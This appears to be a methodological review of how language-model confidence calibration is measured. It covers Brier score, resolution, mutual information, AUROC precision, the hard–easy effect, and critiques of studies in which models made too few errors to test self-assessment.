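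The total Brier score of the two-level model improves from 0.37 at 50% accuracy to 0.046 at 95% and 0.017 at 99%. Yang and colleagues show that the score changes linearly with accuracy when a model's habits are fixed. For this model, the score is 0.73 − 0.72p̄, where p̄ is accuracy. A constant forecast equal to the accuracy would score better than the model at 50% and 99%, and slightly worse at 95%.

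Small samples also inflate resolution, because groups differ in accuracy by chance. If 200 answers are split into ten equal groups and confidence is unrelated to correctness, the measured resolution averages 4.5% of the maximum, more than three times the two-level model's true share at 99% accuracy.

Resolution also ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution, and the problem shows up only in the calibration error, which is 1.

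Calibration error can mislead in the other direction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate their answers for confidence, effort, pleasantness and other qualities, then treated each rating as a forecast of success. Pleasantness predicted success poorly but had a fairly low calibration error because its values stayed close to the average.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

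H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information is the entropy before anyone sees the confidence, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

I = H(p̄) − Σ w_k H(q_k)

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes this as an alternative to meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which psychologists use to compare discrimination with task performance. In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged 998 times whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and was right 855 times, so the entropy of right versus wrong answers was 0.593 bits. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials, which have entropies of 0.093 and 0.793 bits. Their weighted average is about 0.499, so the mutual information is 0.094 bits, or 16% of the original uncertainty.

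Like resolution, mutual information doesn't depend on what the confidence levels are called or whether the higher one goes with more success. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) shows that the log score, which is −log of the probability given to what happened, splits into the same three parts as the Brier score. Its uncertainty term is the entropy, and its resolution term is the mutual information. The log score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does, since one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite.

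Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the outcomes. This limit is 1 bit at 50% accuracy, 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.08 bits at 99%, and it falls in the same way as accuracy approaches zero. Dayan calculated the mutual information for an ideal observer who bases both the answer and the confidence on the same evidence. As the task gets easier, mutual information first rises, because the evidence predicts success better, and then falls, because there are too few errors left to predict.

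*Metacognitive Information Theory* also describes a normalised version, which divides the mutual information by the entropy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this version to language models but notes that it corrects for only one effect of accuracy, and reports accuracy, AUROC and ECE alongside it. For the two-level model, mutual information falls from 0.189 bits at 50% accuracy to 0.037 at 95% and 0.008 at 99%. The normalised version falls from 19% to 13% and 10%, a much gentler decline than that of normalised resolution.

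Mistakes in grading can distort any of these scores. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured normalised mutual information for four models. An earlier version reported that the least accurate model, Mistral, had the most informative confidence. That result depended on faulty grades, which understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points. With correct grades, Mistral fell from first to third. Grading mistakes can distort the scores more as real errors become rarer. If a model is 99% accurate and the grader marks 1% of its right answers as wrong, about half of the apparent errors will be right answers.

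### AUROC

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ · P(C_right = C_wrong)

Accuracy does not appear in the formula, so the expected AUROC stays the same however rare errors are, as long as right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of confidence. For the two-level model, it is 0.75 at any accuracy strictly between 0% and 100%.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used this property to control for accuracy when comparing English with African languages. Discarding correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched African accuracy leaves the expected English AUROC unchanged. Choosing harder English questions could change it, because confidence may also behave differently on harder questions.

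The precision of the AUROC, however, depends heavily on the number of errors. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximate standard error. For n_R right answers, n_W wrong answers and a true AUROC of A, its square is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_R · n_W)

Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). If A is 0.75, then Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. Since A² is 0.5625, the two differences in the formula are 0.0375 and 0.0804, and A(1 − A) is 0.1875. For 200 answers:

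- with 100 errors, SE² = (0.1875 + 99 × 0.0375 + 99 × 0.0804) / 10,000 = 0.00119, so SE = 0.034
- with 10 errors, SE² = (0.1875 + 189 × 0.0375 + 9 × 0.0804) / 1,900 = 0.00421, so SE = 0.065
- with 2 errors, SE² = (0.1875 + 197 × 0.0375 + 1 × 0.0804) / 396 = 0.0193, so SE = 0.139

A measured AUROC of 0.75 would then have a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.82 with 100 errors and 0.62 to 0.88 with 10. With two errors, the interval would run from 0.48 to 1.02, which is above the maximum AUROC of 1. Hanley and McNeil note that such symmetric intervals become unreliable as the AUROC approaches 1.

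These figures treat right answers as the group that Hanley and McNeil call "abnormal". Their approximation is not symmetric, so treating errors as the abnormal group instead raises the standard error to 0.091 with 10 errors and 0.20 with two. The larger figures fit better when right answers cluster near the top of the confidence scale and errors are more spread out. For the two-level model, the standard error can be calculated exactly, and it falls between the two approximations, at 0.070 with 10 errors and 0.15 with two.

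With only two errors, the two-level model's measured AUROC will be close to one of three values. It will be near 0.88 if both errors have 80% confidence, which happens 56% of the time. It will be near 0.63 if one error has 80% confidence and the other 100% (38%), and near 0.38 if both have 100% (6%). None of these is close to the true value of 0.75. Even a model whose confidence is pure noise has a one in eight chance of scoring 0.75 or more with two errors.

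Adding more right answers makes an AUROC estimate only a little more precise. *Resolving power* (2023) reports a simulated test of 10,000 cases, with only 1% in the rarer class. For a true AUROC of 0.65, the 95% interval still ran from about 0.60 to 0.70. For a true AUROC of 0.75, a test at 99% accuracy would need roughly 3,300 to 6,800 answers to match the precision of 200 answers at 50% accuracy.

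*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a simpler and more cautious rule, that the standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the rarer class. For 10 errors, the limit is 0.16. The paper uses this rule to exclude medical prediction tasks with too few cases of either outcome. The rule also applies to a hard test on which a language model has only ten successes.

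If there are no errors, or no successes, there are no pairs to compare and the AUROC is undefined. Researchers often leave such cases out. Grimbly averaged the AUROC over ten levels of question difficulty, omitting any level at which the AUROC was undefined for either language group. The average therefore describes only the levels at which the model had both successes and failures in both groups.

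### Silent and visible failures

The table shows the scores for 200 answers at three levels of accuracy.

| | 50% accuracy (100 errors) | 95% accuracy (10 errors) | 99% accuracy (2 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, confidence always equal to set accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, confidence always 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, confidence always 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Highest possible resolution | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.0099 |
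| Resolution, two-level model | 0.0625 | 0.0028 | 0.00013 |
| Highest possible mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information, two-level model (bits) | 0.189 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Expected AUROC, two-level model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 | 0.034 | 0.065 to 0.091 | 0.14 to 0.20 |

On easy tests, the ECE and the total Brier score both approach zero, their best value, for a model that is certain of everything, and a reader can't tell from either score alone whether it reflects self-knowledge or accuracy. On very hard tests, this problem arises only for a model that always expects to fail. A reader can detect the problem by comparing the Brier score with p̄(1 − p̄), the score for always forecasting the model's average accuracy, p̄. No such comparison works for the ECE, because that constant forecast can already score zero.

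Resolution and mutual information fail in the opposite direction. When errors or successes are rare, both shrink towards zero, their worst value, so a reader who overlooks this may conclude that a model lacks self-knowledge when the test gave it almost no chance to show any.

The AUROC can't be computed when a model gets every task right or every task wrong. With only two errors, it can be computed and looks normal, but it may be far too high or far too low. Readers can tell how little evidence supports it only from the confidence interval or the number of errors.

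## Why hard tests show overconfidence and easy tests show underconfidence

The same person can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977. Their participants chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and stated the probability that they had chosen correctly. People were overconfident on hard sets of questions, less so on easier ones, and underconfident on sets where they got more than about 80% right.

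In that study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted the questions by how many participants had answered them correctly, which exaggerates the effect for a reason explained below. Their later study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), classified questions as easy or hard before anyone answered them. Each of the 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and a question counted as easy if the larger number was more than about 1.84 times the smaller. The 35 participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

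The researchers then divided the change in average confidence between the hard and easy questions by the change in accuracy. This sensitivity ratio is 1 if a person's confidence changes as much as their accuracy and 0 if their confidence doesn't change. It averaged 0.37 for untrained people and 0.30 for people who had practised giving calibrated probabilities. Even for eight people who worked on such judgements, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, it averaged only 0.60.

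### A worked example

Suppose a language model's confidence moves in the right direction as tasks get easier, but too little:

confidence = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7)

Here p is the true pass rate, and the sensitivity ratio is 0.3.

| True pass rate | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | +42 |
| 40% | 61% | +21 |
| 60% | 67% | +7 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 76% | −14 |
| 98% | 78% | −20 |

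An evaluator who used only tasks with a 70% pass rate would find that average confidence matched accuracy exactly. The test would miss the fault, even though the set has plenty of successes and failures and each answer is highly informative about the model's ability. The fault is easiest to see far from the crossing point. With 50 tasks at a 98% pass rate, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points and the standard error of the accuracy is two points. With 50 tasks at a 60% pass rate, the gap and the standard error are both seven points.

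Mixing hard and easy tasks doesn't help if the evaluator looks only at overall averages. Suppose a model passes 42% of the hard tasks with an average confidence of 62%, and 98% of the easy tasks with an average confidence of 78%. If the test has equal numbers of each, accuracy and average confidence are both 70%, which hides a 20-point error in each half. Comparing confidence with accuracy at each level of difficulty reveals these errors directly. The ECE would also reveal them if its bins separated the hard tasks from the easy ones.

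Lichtenstein and Fischhoff noticed this danger in their own results. The trained group had the best calibration score, with an average squared gap of 0.0055, against 0.0100 for the experts and 0.0118 for the untrained group. But the trained group also had the lowest average sensitivity to difficulty, and it happened to score 67% on the test, close to the accuracy of about 63% at which it was neither overconfident nor underconfident. This point was about 78% for the untrained group and 58% for the experts, so a test of a different difficulty could have changed the ranking.

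### How noise and limited knowledge produce the effect

A model can show the hard–easy effect simply because it doesn't know which tasks are hard. If it passes 70% of a mixed set and can't tell the tasks apart, its best forecast for each task is 70%, which is too high for the hard tasks and too low for the easy ones. A model with some information about difficulty should move its forecasts part of the way from 70% towards the true pass rates. Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. In these cases, testing only hard tasks would make a lack of discrimination look like a calibration fault.

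Random error in the reported confidence has a similar effect. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the analysis. Some answers are reported at 95% confidence because error raised the report, so fewer than 95% of the answers at that level are right and people look overconfident. If researchers instead start from events that really have a 95% probability, errors pull the average report towards the middle of the scale and people look underconfident. Erev and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgements.

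Errors in reported confidence that are equally likely to be too high or too low mostly cancel over many answers, except near the ends of the scale. If someone is certain of an answer, but the number they report varies with a standard deviation of 14 points and can't go above 100%, their average report will be about 94%. On a two-choice question, where the scale starts at 50%, someone who is purely guessing will report about 56% on average. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated errors of about this size from almost 40,000 answers, and their model also predicted six points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and six points of underconfidence at 100%.

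Luck in test scores adds to the effect. Suppose a person's true accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on every test. If good luck raises their score to 80% on one test, they look five points underconfident, and if bad luck lowers it to 70% on another, they look five points overconfident. Researchers who also use these scores to measure difficulty will rate the first test as easier than the second. The same thing happens when researchers call questions hard because the participants got them wrong, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did in 1977.

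To remove this luck, Juslin and colleagues measured accuracy on one part of each test and overconfidence on the other. Before any correction, overconfidence in 17 data sets from their own laboratory fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this slope to 0.41, and correcting only for luck reduced it to 0.42. With both corrections, the slope was 0.20 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the 95% interval included slopes as large as 0.47, so a substantial effect could have remained. Juslin and colleagues also advised caution because each correction rests on its own assumptions.

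Merkle showed in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the effect must appear whenever the standard deviation of average confidence across tests, multiplied by its correlation with accuracy, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. A person whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions always meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. A person who is perfectly calibrated on every question also meets it in nearly all realistic cases, because luck makes the scores vary more than the confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect's presence can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

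The size of the slope can still be informative if the tests are large and really differ in difficulty. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model takes many tests, and its true pass rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each test has 50 tasks, luck alone makes measured overconfidence fall by about 0.14 points for each extra point of measured accuracy. With 500 tasks per test, the slope is less than 0.02. The model in the worked example has a slope of 0.7, which luck could not explain at either test size.

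### The case for a real bias

Other psychologists argue that people really do overrate their judgement, for example because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, accept that statistics alone would make overconfidence fall as accuracy rises. But they point out that average confidence minus average accuracy is the same whichever variable goes on which axis. If people report 80% confidence on average and are right 70% of the time, the gap is ten points either way.

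Brenner and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 39 students read a short personality profile and predicted how people with that profile had answered 78 questions about their habits, tastes and preferred jobs. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. Half the students estimated what share of people with the profile had given each answer, and their numbers were almost the same as those of students who rated their confidence about one person. The estimates closely followed how typical each answer seemed of the profile. This suggests that the students judged probability by resemblance, a psychological cause of overconfidence that is separate from random error.

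Juslin and colleagues instead attributed much of the overconfidence in earlier studies to how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, such as that Rome is further north than New York, and rules of thumb that usually work give the wrong answer on these questions. In a review of 130 data sets, average confidence was 73% both on questions researchers had picked and on questions sampled at random from a defined subject. Accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the sampled ones, so the overconfidence nearly disappeared with random sampling.

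Brenner and colleagues had already objected that random sampling removes overconfidence only when the questions are fairly easy. In 25 data sets with randomly sampled questions, people were overconfident in all five where accuracy was 65% or less, by an average of seven points. They were underconfident in all four where accuracy was above 78%, by an average of five points.

Juslin and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. On two-choice questions, the statistical effects would all produce overconfidence when accuracy is below about 75% and underconfidence when it is above. This means overconfidence is clear evidence of a bias only if it also appears on the easier questions. They found no study that used randomly sampled questions and showed significant overconfidence at accuracy above 75%. They also asked why a habit of looking for supporting evidence would reverse once accuracy passed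 75%.

That is a strong argument against a bias explaining the whole pattern, but a smaller bias could still exist alongside the statistical effects. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom had helped develop the error model, developed a method to separate bias from these effects. In a new study, they found more overconfidence than random error could explain.

A bias would also affect the results differently from a lack of sensitivity. If the model in the worked example added ten points to every confidence report, the slope would stay the same but the crossing point would move from a 70% pass rate to 84%. A test at one level of difficulty gives only one gap between confidence and pass rate, so it can't show how much of that gap comes from each fault.

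### Eleven language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for the effect, using six sets of questions and an analysis plan registered in advance. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. Weighting the published results by the number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

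The gap varied a good deal between sets. The averages below cover all 11 models on the five sets from earlier work.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

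In HaluEval, the models judged answers that others had written, so the 52% is the share of those answers that were right and doesn't measure difficulty. The 59% for LSAT-AR averages two very different groups of models. Four got at least 95% of the puzzles right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. On the same puzzles, GPT-4o looked very overconfident, with 36% accuracy and 86% confidence, while o3, a reasoning model also from OpenAI, looked underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 82% confidence.

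BoolQ comes close to the stricter test that Juslin and colleagues proposed for people. Its questions have two options and average accuracy was above 75%, yet ten of the 11 models were overconfident on it. This suggests that models tend to be overconfident in general, in addition to showing the hard–easy effect. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had sampled questions at random from a defined subject instead of using a ready-made set. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

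These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A question is easy if a man has reached 80 and the guess may be off by 20 years. It is hard if it gives little useful information beyond the person's sex and the guess must be within one year.

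The researchers calculated the true probability of success from US government life tables. For a guess k and an allowed error r, it is

P = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The result is an exact pass rate for each guess, so luck in the score can't create a hard–easy effect. The method was a change from the registered plan, which had scored each guess as simply right or wrong.

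At the hardest level, which allowed an error of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At the easiest level, which allowed an error of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two levels while the true probability rose by 82, a sensitivity ratio of 0.56. If the relationship between them were linear, confidence would equal the true probability at about 66%.

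Random error near the end of the scale explains little of the gap at the hardest level. Errors as large as those Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would raise the average report there by about two points, but the observed gap was 25 points. Each question stated the allowed error, so the models had information about difficulty but didn't adjust their confidence enough.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the success probability of the best possible guess. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means confidence stays the same as difficulty rises. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models, though slopes varied widely within each group.

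| Model | Type | Accuracy | Confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

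These models' guesses were about equally accurate, and close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would achieve, so the slopes mainly reflect differences in confidence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also had similar average gaps, of about five and three points, but GPT-4o's confidence changed far less with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average, almost regardless of the allowed error. It would have looked well calibrated on a test that used only questions with a true probability near 80%.

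Some models may have memorized the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models, read the explanations for all the answers, including its own. It found strong signs of specific table values in 22% of them. The share was about 71% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so memory may partly explain their low slopes. Memory is unlikely to explain the low slopes of the two Claude reasoning models, which showed such signs in less than 1% of their answers. On answers with no sign of the tables at all, the slopes of these two models were 0.18 and 0.26, still well below those of most chat models.

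The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, so its figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Reasoning models did much better than chat models, but newer models didn't always do better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a steeper slope than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Calibration results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, include some newer models, but they give only one overall gap per model, which doesn't show how a model's confidence changes with difficulty.

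## Studies in which models almost never failed

Several studies of self-assessment recorded too few errors to answer their research questions. Authors don't always report the number of errors, but readers can usually calculate it from the accuracy and the number of questions.

### A diagnostic test with seven errors

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence follows the evidence it is given. Nazzal generated descriptions of 45 invented patients, and the model had to choose between probable Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems related to depression. The evidence favored either diagnosis strongly or moderately, or was evenly balanced, and it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. There were 15 such conditions, with three patients in each. Every patient appeared in three versions of the prompt, for 135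 trials. The 27 trials with balanced evidence had no right answer, which left 108 to score.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, got 101 of these 108 right (93.5%), with an AUROC of 0.876. Nazzal concluded that its confidence was partly sensitive to whether its answers were correct. Five of the seven errors occurred in the condition where moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs, and two in the condition where moderate evidence was incomplete. The model made no errors in the other ten scored conditions. Each condition had only three patients, each shown three times, so the seven errors came from three to five different patients.

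Hanley and McNeil's formula gives this AUROC a standard error of 0.05 to 0.09. That range is optimistic because the formula assumes the answers are independent, and answers to three versions of the same case are not.

The AUROC is also weak evidence that confidence was lower on the particular answers that were wrong. If every answer had the average confidence of its condition, the AUROC would still be 0.86, so nearly all of the 0.876 could come from lower confidence on certain kinds of patient. Within the condition with five errors, average confidence was 76% on the four right answers and 70% on the wrong ones, but this comparison rests on only nine answers. Nazzal also fitted a regression that adjusted for the prompt and for the strength and quality of the evidence, and found confidence about five points higher on right answers. But all seven errors were on Alzheimer's cases, and the regression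 didn't adjust for which diagnosis the evidence favoured.

Nazzal's main finding about calibration was a failure in one condition, where five of nine answers were wrong. Confidence averaged 72.8% and accuracy was 44.4%, a gap of 28 percentage points. This makes the condition a good place to look for overconfidence, but the study doesn't establish it there. If 72.8% had been exactly the right confidence, nine independent answers would still include five or more errors about 7% of the time. The condition was also the worst of 12, and its nine answers came from three patients.

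Other results in the study hardly depend on errors. Over all 108 answers, the model was clearly underconfident, with average confidence 15 points below accuracy. The standard error of the accuracy was 2.4 points, or about four if the three versions of each case were always all right or all wrong. Confidence fell by about five points when information was missing but by only 0.1 points when it conflicted. That comparison uses only the confidence reports, so it would be just as valid if every answer had been right.

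The study's M-ratio is much more fragile. It divides meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, by d′, a measure of how well the model distinguishes the two diagnoses. Nazzal reported a d′ of 3.46, a meta-d′ of 1.07 and an M-ratio of 0.31, and called these estimates exploratory. GPT-4.1-nano made no errors on the 54 depression cases, which would make d′ infinite, so Nazzal applied a standard correction that in effect adds half an error. One real error on those cases would have lowered d′ to about 3.0.

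Nazzal then gave the same test to four more OpenAI models. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies, and the standard errors come from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
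| GPT-4.1-nano | 93.5% | 7 | 0.876 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 | 0.06 |

Nazzal's own comparison lists GPT-4.1-nano at 94.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.873, which would mean six errors. Nazzal concluded that stronger models don't necessarily discriminate better, citing GPT-4.1-mini, which was more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC. That difference of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error. GPT-5-nano's low AUROC is better supported, because it is based on 31 errors and is two to three standard errors below GPT-4.1-nano's.

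GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, made no errors, but its confidence still varied with the strength and quality of the evidence. Its confidence averaged 79%, so the model was underconfident on this test. Without any errors, the test can't show whether the model would be less confident when it was wrong. Nazzal asked for a harder test with more cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses.

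### The same models on harder cases

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine model set-ups on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 171 right and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna got 168. The researchers had decided to report an AUROC only for models with at least five right and five wrong answers, so the paper lists both models' AUROCs as "not estimable".

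That rule avoided a misleading result. Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 170 answers, all of them right, and less than 90% to the one marked wrong. Its AUROC would have been at least 0.994, but based on a single error, and even that error is doubtful. The question, from the 2011–2012 examination, was about the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, but Sol, Luna and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a class of drugs that slow bone loss. Madrid-García and colleagues suspect that the official answer is out of date.

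The researchers also used 52 descriptions of patients, many with rare diseases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. Sol got 40 right and Luna 33. Their 12 and 19 errors were enough to estimate AUROCs of 0.872 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.96) for Sol and 0.876 (0.77 to 0.96) for Luna. Both models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones much better than chance, which the examination could not have shown. The intervals are too wide to rank the models.

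The smaller, harder set gave a less precise measure of how far average confidence was from accuracy. Sol was 4.4 points overconfident on that set, but the standard error of its accuracy was almost six points. On the examination questions, Luna's confidence was five to six points too low, with a standard error of only about one point.

Good calibration on the easy set didn't always carry over to the harder one. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, got 92% to 93% of the examination questions right, with an ECE of 0.010 in English and 0.030 in Spanish. On the patient descriptions, its confidence averaged 66% and its accuracy was 50%, a gap of 16 points, or a little over two standard errors. Difficulty isn't the only difference between the sets, because the examination questions have four or five options and the patient descriptions have up to 18. Still,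 a buyer who saw only the examination results would not have expected this gap.

### Constant certainty on school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems that nearly all strong models have been able to solve since about 2024. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, a study for Scale AI, which runs public rankings of models. They had found o3 better calibrated than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam and wanted to know whether it was just less confident on everything. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

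| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |

The test answered Han and colleagues' question. It showed that o3's confidence was much too low on problems it nearly always solved, and a test it often failed would have shown this less clearly. But the table doesn't show which model best predicts its own mistakes. o3-mini and o1 reported 100% confidence almost every time, so their 4% is just their failure rate.

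A high calibration error is equally ambiguous. Suppose a model with o3's accuracy gave 87% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. Its average confidence would also be 84%, and its calibration error would be 13%, three times that of o1, even though it identified every mistake. o3 was probably not like this, because the researchers looked through its answers and saw no obvious pattern in when it gave low confidence. An AUROC would have been a better check. The researchers used GSM8K's training problems, and if they used all of the roughly 7,500, about 250 of o3's answers were marked wrong, which is enough for a precise estimate.

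The 24% also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, it didn't provide the explanation, but it stopped giving scores below 50% and its calibration error fell to 9%. Its accuracy hardly changed.

### All right or all wrong within small groups

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) studied whether models can tell their own words from a user's. Six models with downloadable weights either received both words of a pair or received the first and supplied the second. They then judged where the second word had come from and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

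In the first experiment, all 1,728 judgements about the models' own words were correct. The task was trivial because the word was still in the conversation when the model judged it. The researchers measured discrimination with gamma, which compares every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer that differ in confidence. It is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the incorrect answer does. Like the AUROC, gamma can be calculated only when there are both successes and failures. Some models' judgements about the user's words were also all correct, so gamma was undefined and the researchers left those results blank.

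The second experiment was much harder because models went through a whole list of word pairs before answering any questions about them. They identified 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own. Even with these accuracies, which seem ideal for measuring discrimination, about 5,190 of the 9,600 possible gamma values couldn't be calculated. Ranjan and colleagues calculated gamma separately for each conversation and each source, so each value rested on only five or ten answers, and it couldn't be calculated when those answers were all right, all wrong or all equally confident. In one extreme case, a version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations and every one right in the other 24.

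Gamma is crude in groups this small, even when it is defined. If a group has one error and the model uses only two levels of confidence, gamma can only be −1 or +1. Leaving out the groups where gamma is undefined may also bias comparisons. The researchers concluded that telling models whether they were right weakened the link between confidence and correctness. But this feedback raised average accuracy on the models' own words from 38% to 57%, so it may have changed which groups had mixed results and entered the analysis. Pooling answers across conversations would have avoided most of the undefined values, but it would also have mixed conversations of different difficulty.

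### Many errors in total, fewer for the best models

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Each model answered every question under three prompts and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, which produced 270,900 answers. Godoy concluded that the models' confidence was well calibrated. As evidence, the paper reports that answers with the highest confidence were right more than 90% of the time and that accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

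The models averaged 81.3% accuracy, so about 50,000 answers were wrong. Even o3 Pro, the best model, made about 240 errors under each prompt, enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.75 with a standard error below 0.02. The three prompts repeat the same questions, so together they provide less independent evidence than the total number of answers suggests.

Godoy reports weaker evidence than these numbers would allow. Six of the models were right more than 90% of the time overall, so they could pass the 90% test even if their confidence had nothing to do with their errors. The steady fall in accuracy comes from figures that combine models and subjects. Average accuracy was 94% in the human sciences and 63% in mathematics, so a model that was merely less confident about mathematics would produce such a pattern. The text gives no ECE or AUROC for any single model. The conclusion may be right for the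 20 models taken together, but it isn't established for the best ones. Someone could check this using the published answers.

Alvorada-Bench also took its questions from PDF files and matched them to official answers automatically. If this went wrong for 1% of the questions, the 45 affected would make up about a fifth of o3 Pro's errors but less than 3% of the roughly 1,800 errors made by GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model.

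### Why wrong answer keys matter most near the ceiling

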